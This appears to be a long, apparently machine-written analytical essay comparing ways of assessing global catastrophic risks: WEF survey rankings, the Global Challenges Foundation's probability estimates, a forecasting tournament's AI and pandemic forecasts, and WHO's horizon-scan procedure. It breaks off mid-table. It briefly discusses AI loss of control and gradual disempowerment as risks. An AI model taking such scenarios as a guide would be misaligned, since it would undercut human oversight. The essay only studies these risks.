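The 2025 and 2026 rankings come closest to being fairly comparable, because the only change to the list of risks was a new name for the cyber entry. Between those two years, AI rose from sixth to fifth place in the ranking of risks over the next ten years, but a slightly different set of respondents could easily account for a move of one place.

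### Twelve technologies in the 2017 survey

For the 2017 edition, the Forum also asked about 12 emerging technologies one at a time, including AI and robotics (as a single item), biotechnologies, geoengineering, 3D printing and blockchain. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how likely each technology was to bring "significant benefits" within ten years, and how likely it was to bring "severe negative consequences". They also rated their confidence in these answers.

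The average score was 5.6 for benefits, which corresponds to a probability between 55% and 75%, and 3.8 for negative consequences, which corresponds to one between 25% and 45%. Every technology scored higher for benefits than for harm. The Forum concluded that respondents were broadly optimistic.

The wording made that result more likely, because the survey set a lower threshold for benefits, which had to be significant, than for harms, which had to be severe. The averages are also less optimistic than they appear, since a 25% to 45% chance that a typical new technology will do severe harm within a decade is quite high. The survey did not ask whether the benefits would be large enough to compensate.

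AI and robotics, biotechnologies, and new computing technologies scored above average for both benefits and harm. Geoengineering had the lowest score for benefits and the fourth-highest for harm. Respondents also chose the three technologies that would most worsen each of five categories of global risk. AI and robotics came first for economic, geopolitical and technological risks.

The survey also asked which three of the 12 technologies most needed better governance. More than 40% of respondents chose AI and robotics, and more than 40% chose biotechnologies. If respondents had chosen at random, about 25% would have picked each technology.

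What respondents wanted is less clear. The Forum noted that most countries regulated AI only lightly, while biotechnologies tended to be highly regulated. The questionnaire defined governance as rules, norms, standards and institutions that help people maximise benefits and minimise harm. A biologist who thought the existing rules too strict could therefore choose biotechnologies, and so could someone who feared bioterrorism. The module covered technology in more detail than the main ranking, but neither separated misuse from accidents.

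### The 2026 method and results

The Forum collected responses for the 2026 edition from 12 August to 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 and used 1,302, after removing apparent duplicates, responses completed in under two minutes and those that answered only the demographic questions. Of these respondents, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk. For each of the 33 risks, the Forum took a simple average of the severity scores for the two-year horizon and another for the ten-year horizon.

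Of the respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from governments and international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or North America. The Forum also asked about area of expertise, but its published chart of the sample leaves that out, so readers cannot tell how many respondents knew much about AI or biology.

*The Global Risks Report 2026*, by the World Economic Forum (2026), gives these ranks for four of the technological risks:

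| Risk | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 33rd | 25th |

AI rose 25 places between the two-year and ten-year rankings, more than any other risk. Its average severity rose from 3.50 to 5.28. About a quarter of respondents rated its severity 5 or higher over two years, compared with nearly three quarters over ten.

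Frontier technologies, the entry that includes biotechnology, ranked last of all risks in the survey's two-year outlook. The Forum discussed the entry in a chapter on quantum technologies, and none of the edition's six in-depth chapters is about biotechnology. Engineered pandemics feature little in either the ranking or the choice of chapters.

### Is AI risk distant, or counted elsewhere?

The World Economic Forum offered two explanations for why AI ranked 30th among risks over the next two years. Respondents may see the risk as relatively distant, or they may count it as part of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation.

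There is fairly good evidence that AI ranks higher over ten years than over two because respondents see its risks as distant. Some slow-moving environmental risks show almost the same pattern. Biodiversity loss rises from 26th place over two years to 2nd over ten, and critical change to Earth systems rises from 24th to 3rd. Respondents were also less gloomy about technology than about any other category. The share who expected a calm or stable technological outlook fell from 32% over two years to 18% over ten.

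AI came eighth when the Forum asked each respondent to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. This seems odd, because respondents rated AI a minor risk over two years and a grave one over ten, and the likely reason is the way the Forum counted. Of the 33 risks, 23 received 2% of the choices or less, so AI's 4%, or around 50 people, was enough for eighth place. A small group that is very worried about AI affects this ranking much more than it affects an average of 1,105 scores.

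In a separate survey, the Forum asked more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies to choose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI came first in three countries and in the top five in 20. Executives in those countries evidently consider the risk near, although they may be thinking of harm to their industries rather than a catastrophe.

Respondents may be counting AI under other risks, because many of its near-term harms have their own entries. Over two years, misinformation came second, armed conflict fifth, and unemployment, whose definition includes jobs lost to automation, 13th. But the ten-year ratings included the same entries, and AI came fifth there. Counting its harms elsewhere should have lowered its long-term rank too.

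The explanation could still hold if respondents expected different harms later on. Deepfakes already belong under misinformation, for example, but a gradual loss of human control over AI has no other obvious entry. The survey did not ask which harms respondents had in mind, so its results cannot show whether this happened. The Forum could test the explanation by telling half of a future sample to include every harm from AI in the AI score, even if another entry also covers it. A much higher two-year score in that half would support the explanation. For now, there is more evidence for distance.

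### Who advises the Forum now

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, was on the Advisory Board in 2015 but not in 2017. The 2017 board included Al Gore, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and Ursula von der Leyen, but nobody from his Oxford institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The 2017 report had three academic advisers: the National University of Singapore, the Oxford Martin School and a risk centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The same three appear in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021).

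The 2025 and 2026 boards each had 25 members, 21 of whom served on both. None is listed with an institute devoted to existential or global catastrophic risk. The closest is perhaps Daniel Ralph of the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which is separate from Cambridge's centre for existential risk. Pardis Sabeti, a Harvard geneticist who works on infectious diseases, knows much more about viruses than most of the survey's respondents do. Nita Farahany of Duke University is an expert on the law and ethics of new technologies.

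Most of the other seats belong to people with broader expertise, including the economists Beatrice Weder di Mauro, Jonathan Ostry and Danny Quah, the historian Niall Ferguson, and Azeem Azhar and Amy Webb, who are known for analysing technological trends. The four newcomers in 2026 came from Infosys, Zurich Insurance Group, Marsh and S&P Global. They mostly replaced other company representatives, since three of the four people who left had worked for Zurich Insurance, Marsh or S&P. The fourth was Effy Vayena, a bioethicist in Zurich.

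Catastrophic-risk research was represented in another group, the Global Future Council on Complex Risks. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) lists 21 members, including Maxime Stauffer of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) lists a similar council on "frontier risks" among the expert groups the Forum drew on. Neither report describes what individual council members contributed, and the 2026 acknowledgements list no such council. The Forum also interviewed experts and held workshops for the 2026 edition, so some catastrophic-risk researchers may have taken part without sitting on any board.

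The Forum gave AI its own entry, and respondents ranked it among the top six risks over ten years, after the catastrophic-risk researcher had left the board. The spread of chatbots and image generators among the public is a more likely cause than the researcher's advice, and the current definition of the AI entry mentions generative AI. Researchers may have helped indirectly, by persuading the public or other advisers, but AI's rise evidently did not require one of them to be on the board.

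### What the chapters on AI cite

Catastrophic-risk researchers kept some influence over the text after they lost their place on the board. Stuart Russell, who had helped write the AI box in 2015, contributed another box in 2017. In it, he proposed that machines should pursue people's true objectives without being certain what they are, and learn about them by watching how people behave. A machine with this uncertainty might let people switch it off. Two members of the Forum's staff wrote the surrounding chapter, which discusses superintelligence as a possible existential threat. They cited books by two Oxford colleagues, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter than Us*.

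The 2026 chapter, "AI at large", covers unemployment, the loss of purpose in people's lives, and military AI. Its 26 endnotes cite the International Monetary Fund, Microsoft, earlier Forum publications, and studies of mental health and energy use, among other sources. The main source on military AI is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Three endnotes cite one of its reports, on military decision-making.

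Two of the endnotes cite work on catastrophic AI risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, supports a passage on how AI could slowly take over functions that now give people influence over the economy, culture and government. It therefore supports the chapter's gravest claim, that loss of control to AI is "the ultimate threat to societies". Its subtitle refers to "systemic existential risks", but the chapter does not use the word "existential". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is a broad survey of dangers from AI, but the Forum cited it only for the use of AI in the war in Ukraine.

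The chapter gives one paragraph to misuse by criminals and terrorists. The Forum warned that small groups may eventually be able to use AI to design bioweapons, attack infrastructure or spread disinformation on a large scale. The warning has no endnote, although there is a good deal of research on each of these dangers and the chapter does cite a source for its claim about losing control to AI. Readers would have to look elsewhere to learn how likely such an attack is or which groups could carry one out.

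### Perceptions and predictions

A sceptic could object that the survey measures how much well-connected people are thinking about an issue, not how dangerous it is. The Forum still draws respondents largely from its own network, and the news reaches all of them at once.

Several results from 2026 fit this objection. After a year of disputes over tariffs, geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first in the two-year ranking, but it ranked only 19th over ten years. Every environmental risk received a lower two-year severity score than the year before. The Forum described this as a shift away from concern about the environment and gave no evidence that the physical dangers had shrunk. Crime and illicit economic activity fell from 15th to 29th in the ten-year ranking, though no obvious event in those 12 months would have improved the outlook for the next decade that much. The average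 scores may be so close that small changes in opinion, or in who responded, move a risk many places.

The objection has limits. Trade disputes did become more dangerous in 2025, and a good survey should reflect that. Respondents also did not simply repeat the headlines, since they ranked AI 30th among risks over the next two years despite the many stories about it that summer.

The Forum calls its survey a perception survey and does not claim to measure danger directly. Saadia Zahidi, its managing director, wrote in the preface that the report describes possible futures so that leaders can prevent or manage them, and that it "does not offer predictions". That is a reasonable answer to anyone who reads the ranks as forecasts. The opinions of powerful people are also worth knowing because they affect which risks receive money and attention.

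The Forum prints the results as "global risks ranked by severity", and Zahidi has called the report an early warning system. A warning is useful only if the perceptions behind it are related to future events. The best evidence that they are comes from Niu and colleagues, who found that the survey's older likelihood scores helped a model reproduce past events. The Forum no longer collects those scores, so the finding does not apply to the current ranking. In 2028 nobody will be able to say whether an average severity of 3.50 for AI was right, because the Forum did not define which events would show it to be wrong.

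## Probability estimates: the Global Challenges Foundation report and forecasting tests

A month after the World Economic Forum published its 2015 ranking, the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm put probabilities on several of the same dangers. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, criticised the Forum's survey for leaving respondents to decide what each point on its scales meant. Unlike such scores, probabilities for a defined event in a defined period let people see how far they disagree, and events may eventually show whose estimate was closer.

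### How the Foundation chose twelve risks

Dennis Pamlin managed the project for the Foundation. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford wrote the chapter that describes the twelve risks. Pamlin wrote and edited the rest, including the chapter on probabilities. Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, led the literature review behind the list. Nick Bostrom made the cooperation with Oxford possible.

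Baum's review started from 178 books and reports. Forty of them surveyed at least three global dangers, and the reviewers could obtain 22 of those. They added ten editions of the Forum's report, counted as one source, and recorded every danger each source mentioned. Climate change appeared in 21 sources, nuclear war in 18, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in 13 each, and AI in 11. The reviewers then checked the websites of 19 organisations that worked on several such dangers, and only five mentioned AI.

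A danger stayed on the list only if it could lead to what Pamlin and Armstrong called an "infinite impact" and people could reduce either its probability or its damage. Nearby gamma-ray bursts, for example, failed the second test. Pamlin and Armstrong then took the list to two workshops in January 2014, one at the Future of Humanity Institute and one at the London office of the reinsurer Munich Re. The participants removed nothing and added "global system collapse", although they agreed that there was little research on it.

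The acknowledgements name 23 people who took part in the workshops or helped in other ways. Seven of them held posts at the Future of Humanity Institute, including Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord. Catastrophic-risk researchers therefore had much more influence over this list of risks than over the Forum's. The review method also somewhat favoured their interests, because it counted how often authors wrote about a danger, and most people who survey many extreme dangers at once belong to the field.

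### What "infinite impact" means

An infinite impact is either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it never recovers. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which also covers a permanent loss of potential.

Pamlin and Armstrong also defined an "infinite impact threshold", a disaster large enough to start a chain of events that might end that way. Experts they consulted suggested two billion quick deaths as a provisional figure. Elsewhere, the report uses a far lower bar of two billion people "negatively affected", or two billion suffering. Pamlin noted that about two billion people were already living in poverty. Readers cannot be sure which of these events the report's probabilities refer to.

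The word "infinite" causes trouble in the formula that the authors used for risk:

risk = probability × impact

If the impact is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so a danger with a 1% chance ranks equal to one with a one-in-a-million chance. The authors said they did not mean "infinite" literally, and they offered a finite number for readers who needed one. They assumed that humanity would last another 50 million years, with six billion people alive at a time, each living 100 years. That makes 500,000 generations, or 3 quadrillion people. At $28 million per life, the loss is about $84 sextillion, or 8.4 × 10²² dollars (the authors printed $86 sextillion).

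Using the finite number hardly helps. The report's smallest probability of infinite impact is 0.00003%, for a super-volcano. Multiplying that by $8.4 × 10²² gives about $25 quadrillion, or about 360 times the $70 trillion that the Future of Humanity Institute used for yearly world output in its 2014 brief. By this calculation, every danger on the list would justify spending everything people have, and the result depends almost entirely on the value given to people who do not exist yet.

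### Where the probabilities came from

| Risk | Chance of reaching the threshold | Chance of infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |

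The figures cover the next 100 years, or 200 for climate change. The asteroid estimate rests on a good deal of data about craters and orbits, but the estimates for the three new technologies have no such basis. Pamlin acknowledged this, calling all the numbers rough and the AI estimate a guess by "interested experts". He hoped that later work would replace the numbers.

For AI, he wrote that the only existing estimates came from a small group, many of whom had a passion for the subject. The endnote cites a survey that Sandberg and Bostrom carried out at the 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel with its readers' comments. The threshold and the infinite impact have the same range, from zero to one in ten, because most experts assumed that an AI able to do the lesser damage could also do the greater. The range reflects how little anyone knew, but it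 is wide enough to include almost any later opinion.

The endnotes for synthetic biology and nanotechnology cite the same Oxford survey along with several papers, one of which has "exaggerated perils" in its title. The survey's participants gave a median chance of 2% that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Pamlin printed 0.01% for both in the Foundation's report, 200 and 500 times lower, respectively. He may have had good reasons, but he does not explain in the chapter how he combined the sources.

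The synthetic biology estimate is also hard to reconcile with the one for natural pandemics. The table's figures imply that a natural pandemic that reached the threshold would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of going on to an infinite impact, compared with 1 in 100 for an engineered organism. Pamlin explained the low figure for natural pandemics by noting that disease leaves buildings, machines and most of the ecosystem intact, but the same would generally be true of an engineered virus. An attacker might design something deadlier, but that does not obviously explain a 500-fold difference.

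None of the three estimates measures misuse alone. The synthetic biology estimate covers laboratory leaks as well as war and terrorism. An endnote reports 395 incidents in US government laboratories between 2003 and 2009 in which dangerous agents may have been released, and seven related infections. Armstrong's account of AI is mostly about misalignment, though it also mentions AI-enabled warfare. The nanotechnology estimate comes closest to measuring misuse, because the main fear was that small groups could cheaply manufacture large arsenals.

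Pamlin defended printing such figures on the grounds that planners who have no number tend to act as if the probability were zero. The Forum's survey gives his argument some support. The top of the Foundation's range for AI, 10% in a century, is about 1% in a decade if the danger is constant, since 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.01. On the likelihood scale that the Forum adopted for its 2017 edition, anything below 5% in ten years received a 1, the lowest score. Someone who accepted the Foundation's highest figure would therefore have given AI the same score as something impossible.

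### The Foundation's 2026 report on military AI

The Foundation has since stopped using this approach to AI. It published *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) on 15 December 2025, with chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids. Synthetic biology and nanotechnology have no chapters of their own. The chapters are numbered 1 to 5, apparently not as a ranking. Orback explains in the foreword, titled *Forward*, that each risk gets a short overview followed by an expert's article, and that the purpose is to stimulate debate.

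Specialists in each subject have replaced the Oxford researchers as authors. Denton and Rockström co-chair the Earth Commission, a group of scientists who study the limits of the planet's systems. Wilfred Wan, who wrote on weapons of mass destruction, works at a peace research institute in Stockholm. Denise Garcia, who wrote the chapter on AI, is a professor of political science at Northeastern University and a member of an international commission on military AI. Garcia (2025) gives no probabilities and does not compare AI with the other four risks.

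Armstrong wrote about machines that might outthink humanity, whereas Garcia writes about decision support systems, software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. Several armies already use them. In the sequence she describes, the software shortens the time for a decision, commanders come to rely on its advice, and an error or a hacked system leads both sides to misjudge each other. The gravest case is AI in the command and early-warning systems for nuclear weapons, where a false alarm could start a war neither side wanted.

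Only part of her chapter is about misuse, such as an enemy feeding the software false data to cause harm. Most of it is about accidents with systems that armed forces deploy deliberately and regard as legitimate. Her evidence is strongest on the lack of rules. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, but it is voluntary, and UN talks on autonomous weapons, held since 2017, have not produced a binding agreement. In November 2024, 165 states voted for a UN resolution on military AI and two voted against.

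This chapter is more useful to a government official than an estimate of "0–10%" because it identifies particular systems and gaps in the law. But it does not help someone who must divide a budget between military AI and engineered viruses. That decision requires comparing the sizes of the two risks, and it is unclear whether anyone can do so reliably.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events a few months or years away (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The experts worked on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general.

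Three months earlier, the Future of Humanity Institute had published *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a report co-written by two of the organisers. It argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk poorly. Forecasters normally improve because they soon learn whether they were right, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to help them. It is also difficult to find near-term events that reliably indicate what will happen in the distant future.

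The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed groups. Finally, participants read another group's arguments and could revise their answers again. The tournament included 59 numbered questions, many with several target dates, and people typically spent dozens of hours on them.

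The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions about the next few years, but for questions about 2100 they asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came close. They reasoned that a careful group should arrive near the truth, so predicting its answer should take similar effort to predicting the truth itself. But this method also rewards people for sharing a common error, so a forecaster who notices a danger that everyone else overlooks earns nothing by reporting it.

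The Forecasting Research Institute's full account of the results, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives these median estimates for the period to 2100. A catastrophe is the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any case with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists in the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
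| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

The specialists were more worried in every row. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) stresses the gap over AI, which is the largest in percentage points. The ratio between the estimates is larger for extinction by an engineered pathogen, at a hundred to one.

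For synthetic biology, the superforecasters' figures are surprisingly close to the 1% and 0.01% that the Foundation had published seven years earlier. This is weak confirmation at best, because the two sets of estimates used different definitions and periods, and participants who looked for published estimates may well have found the Foundation's.

The organisers were more surprised that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of argument, even though both had an incentive to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when no result that could prove them wrong is due for decades. The disagreement may also have come from general views about how the world works, such as whether societies usually adapt to new dangers in time, which a few new facts do not change.

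*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* nevertheless uses the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of faster science against the danger that it will help someone cause a biological disaster. It treats the forecasts as the "gold standard" for that danger but warns that they are not necessarily correct. If the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differ a hundredfold, the choice between them can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

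### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's questions, which was enough for a first test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had been wrong about AI, the superforecasters much more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

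| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' in each row gives a rough measure of how far these results favour the specialists' view of AI progress. The ratios are about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. The four outcomes are far from independent, since the same advances in language models lie behind all of them, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The fair combined ratio is therefore probably nearer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1, the approximate product of the four ratios, which would be strong evidence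 if the outcomes were independent.

The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right in that case.

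Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the average participant did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not outperform the trend. The questions favored these rules because many were about rare events that did not happen. Even so, the result is a reason to be modest about how much experts add to forecasts over a few years, and there is no trend to extend when forecasting human extinction.

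### Why this says little about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' forecasting accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the least accurate quarter, so accuracy could not be used to decide whose estimates to adopt.

Part of the reason is that the two kinds of question test different things. For AI to kill most of humanity, it must become powerful enough, someone must misuse it or lose control of it, and defences must fail:

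P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(misuse or loss of control, given powerful AI) × P(defences fail, given both)

The benchmark questions bear almost entirely on the first term. A superforecaster who had underestimated AI progress should raise that term, but could still believe the other two are tiny. The same applies to engineered pandemics, where falling DNA synthesis costs would be some evidence of who could make a virus but very little evidence of who would want to.

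The absence of a catastrophe since 2022 also gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate, because both implied that humanity would almost certainly survive these years. If the chance of extinction by AI is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the specialists' 3% amounts to about 0.12% over the first three years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.015%. If the danger lies mainly in later decades, as most people who worry about it assumed in 2022, the early years are even less informative.

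More questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. Given how fast AI has progressed since 2022, both figures now look too low, and 1% looks much too low. A second large error on AI would be a good reason to give the superforecasters' views on AI less weight, but it still wouldn't be a reason to accept 3% as the chance of extinction.

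The Forecasting Research Institute has also set up panels that report more often. In November 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose 339 members come from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. They answer new questions roughly every month, which provides the frequent feedback that the 2022 tournament lacked.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) drew on an earlier panel and dealt with misuse more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and biosecurity experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model had already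 done so by the time the study came out. Although the 1.5% estimate is itself an untested judgement, conditional questions like this one are more useful than a single estimate for 2100, because the condition can be checked and the answer points to something a government could act on.

### How far apart the experts are

Estimates from outside the tournament do not narrow the range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a common nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe, collects several. In March 2026, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave an average probability of 5% for human extinction or something close to it by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. In 2020, Toby Ord put the total at one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. The superforecasters' estimate for AI was 0.38%, about 26 times lower than Ord's.

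Individual researchers disagree even more. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, thinks the chance is effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out why. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and the experts least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried.

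This could mean that people become worried once they understand the arguments, or equally that people who were already worried chose to read them. A single survey isn't enough to determine which is true. Following the same researchers before and after they studied the subject would help. The tournament came close to such an experiment, and months of exposure to the other side's arguments changed few minds.

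*The Economics of p(doom)* handles the uncertainty sensibly by treating the published figures as rough guesses. It works out the highest probability of extinction that a well-meaning planner should tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. Any estimate can be compared with this limit, but the limit depends on how much the planner values future people, which is a moral question that forecasters can't settle.

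### The "Democratising Risk" dispute

Two members of the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made that moral question the centre of *Democratising Risk*, a long critique published in December 2021. They argued that the field's most influential school, which they named the "techno-utopian approach", rests on three beliefs that most people do not share: that humanity should use technology to become something greater, that a larger total of happiness is always better, and that the distant future matters more than almost anything else.

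Cremer and Kemp objected first to definitions like Bostrom's, which depend on such beliefs. They wanted to separate the study of what could kill everyone from the debate about how bad that would be, and both from the question of which kind of society is best. They also thought the field sorted dangers into arbitrary categories and neglected the methods of ordinary disaster research, such as the study of vulnerability and exposure. The Foundation's 2015 list, which gave one probability for each technology, is a fair example of the approach they criticized.

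The other main objection was that a small, unrepresentative group was making judgements on behalf of everyone. Some of its members had discussed drastic remedies, such as Bostrom's idea of worldwide surveillance to stop people from building dangerous technologies. Cremer and Kemp asked for a more diverse field and for public deliberation over its policy advice. They also reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding. If such fears were common, published estimates may agree more closely than private ones.

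Researchers have largely accepted the critique's point about definitions. Sundaram and Mani left potential out of their definition, and Pamlin and Armstrong had done much the same six years before the critique appeared. The field's own literature surveys confirm that its membership is narrow.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field's values has met more resistance. Some readers replied that the pair had assembled their "approach" from several people's opinions and that few researchers held all of it. Others denied that concern about catastrophe requires such beliefs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that standard cost-benefit analysis, counting only the interests of people alive today, already justifies far more spending than governments undertake. This is a good answer to the charge that the conclusions depend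 on a utopian philosophy, but a weaker one to the criticism of method, because the analysis still needs a probability of catastrophe, and the available estimates come mostly from the same small field.

The tournament is relevant to the third dispute, over who should take part. The public sample forecast much worse than the experts and superforecasters, which gives little support to the idea that a wider public would produce better probabilities. Insiders were less wrong than outsiders about AI progress, so the results do not show that insiders are simply alarmists either. But skill at forecasting does not give anyone special authority to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe, or how much a life in the distant future is worth. The Foundation's threshold of two billion deaths came from a few experts consulted during the writing, and a forecasting record cannot be used to judge that choice.

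## The World Health Organization's 2021 scan of dual-use technologies

While co-writing *Democratising Risk*, which complained that a small group was making judgements for everyone, Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was helping the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, collect judgements from a more varied group. The resulting publication, *Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns*, lists 15 priorities in the life sciences that could cause concern over the next two decades. Altmetric, which tracks mentions of publications, dates it to 22 October 2021.

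WHO's report is a horizon scan, which has a different purpose from a ranking or a forecast. The experts proposed the issues themselves, debated them and voted on which to keep, whereas the World Economic Forum's respondents score a list written by others.

### Kemp's part in the scan

WHO organised the scan. CSER describes the report as "prepared by Luke Kemp" and names three co-authors, Kai Ilchmann, Soatiana Rajatonirina and Anna Laura Ross. The same four people organised a companion scan of technologies that might help or harm global health, and WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies* (2022) lists Kemp as a consultant to the unit responsible.

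The companion report lists the 16 experts who stayed to the end. One, Clarissa Rios Rojas, worked at CSER. The others included medicines regulators, a journal editor, a biomedical engineering specialist and several public health academics. This evidence suggests that catastrophic-risk researchers played a large part in running WHO's scans, though they cast only a small share of the votes.

In the companion scan, the organisers decided whom to invite, merged overlapping proposals, calculated the rankings and wrote up the results, but the experts did the scoring. Kemp therefore probably had more say over the method and the text than Anders Sandberg had as one of 18 advisers to the World Economic Forum. Kemp influenced the list less directly, through the choice of people and the wording of issues.

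### How the IDEA procedure works

WHO used a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a recent descendant of the Delphi technique. In a classic Delphi, experts fill in a questionnaire alone, see a summary of the group's answers and fill it in again, often for several rounds and often until they roughly agree. They never talk to one another directly, so nobody has to contradict a prominent expert in person. But a summary of scores conveys little about why people gave them.

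In IDEA, participants score privately, hold a discussion, and then score privately again. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* that the discussion is meant to share information and settle what the terms mean. Participants don't have to agree, and the organisers combine the final scores by arithmetic.

The following example of the procedure, including its figures, comes from the companion scan, not the dual-use one. The organisers began with people they knew, asked them to recommend others, and searched the literature for more. They invited 33 experts, and 29 accepted. These 29 consulted about 270 other people, by WHO's estimate, and then proposed 68 issues. Merging the overlapping proposals left 58.

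Each expert then privately gave every issue a score from 1 to 100 for its impact and plausibility, and noted whether they had heard of it before. Some people score generously and others harshly, so the organisers standardised the results:

z = (expert's score for the issue − expert's average score) / standard deviation of that expert's scores

A z-score of 1 means that the expert rated the issue one standard deviation above their own average. If the standard deviation is 10, a generous expert whose scores average 80 gives a z-score of 1 by scoring an issue 90, while a harsh expert who averages 30 does so with a 40. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept the top 27.

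The organisers sent the experts this shortlist with each issue's rank, the comments and the share of experts who already knew of it. Each expert was asked to research at least two issues that they had not proposed. Because of the pandemic, the experts held their February 2021 discussion in an online forum, with two two-hour meetings. Sixteen experts then privately scored the shortlist again. The organisers cut it by about half and merged four issues into two, and the group agreed to stop at 15 issues.

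WHO grouped the 15 by whether they were likely to become prominent within five years, in five to ten years, or later. It did not list them in order of score because it thought that would give "an undue sense of certainty and precision".

### An invented example

Suppose five experts score two issues. Issue A is a familiar danger, and Issue B is a new technique that only Expert 3 has read much about.

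| Expert | A before discussion | A after | B before discussion | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 65 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
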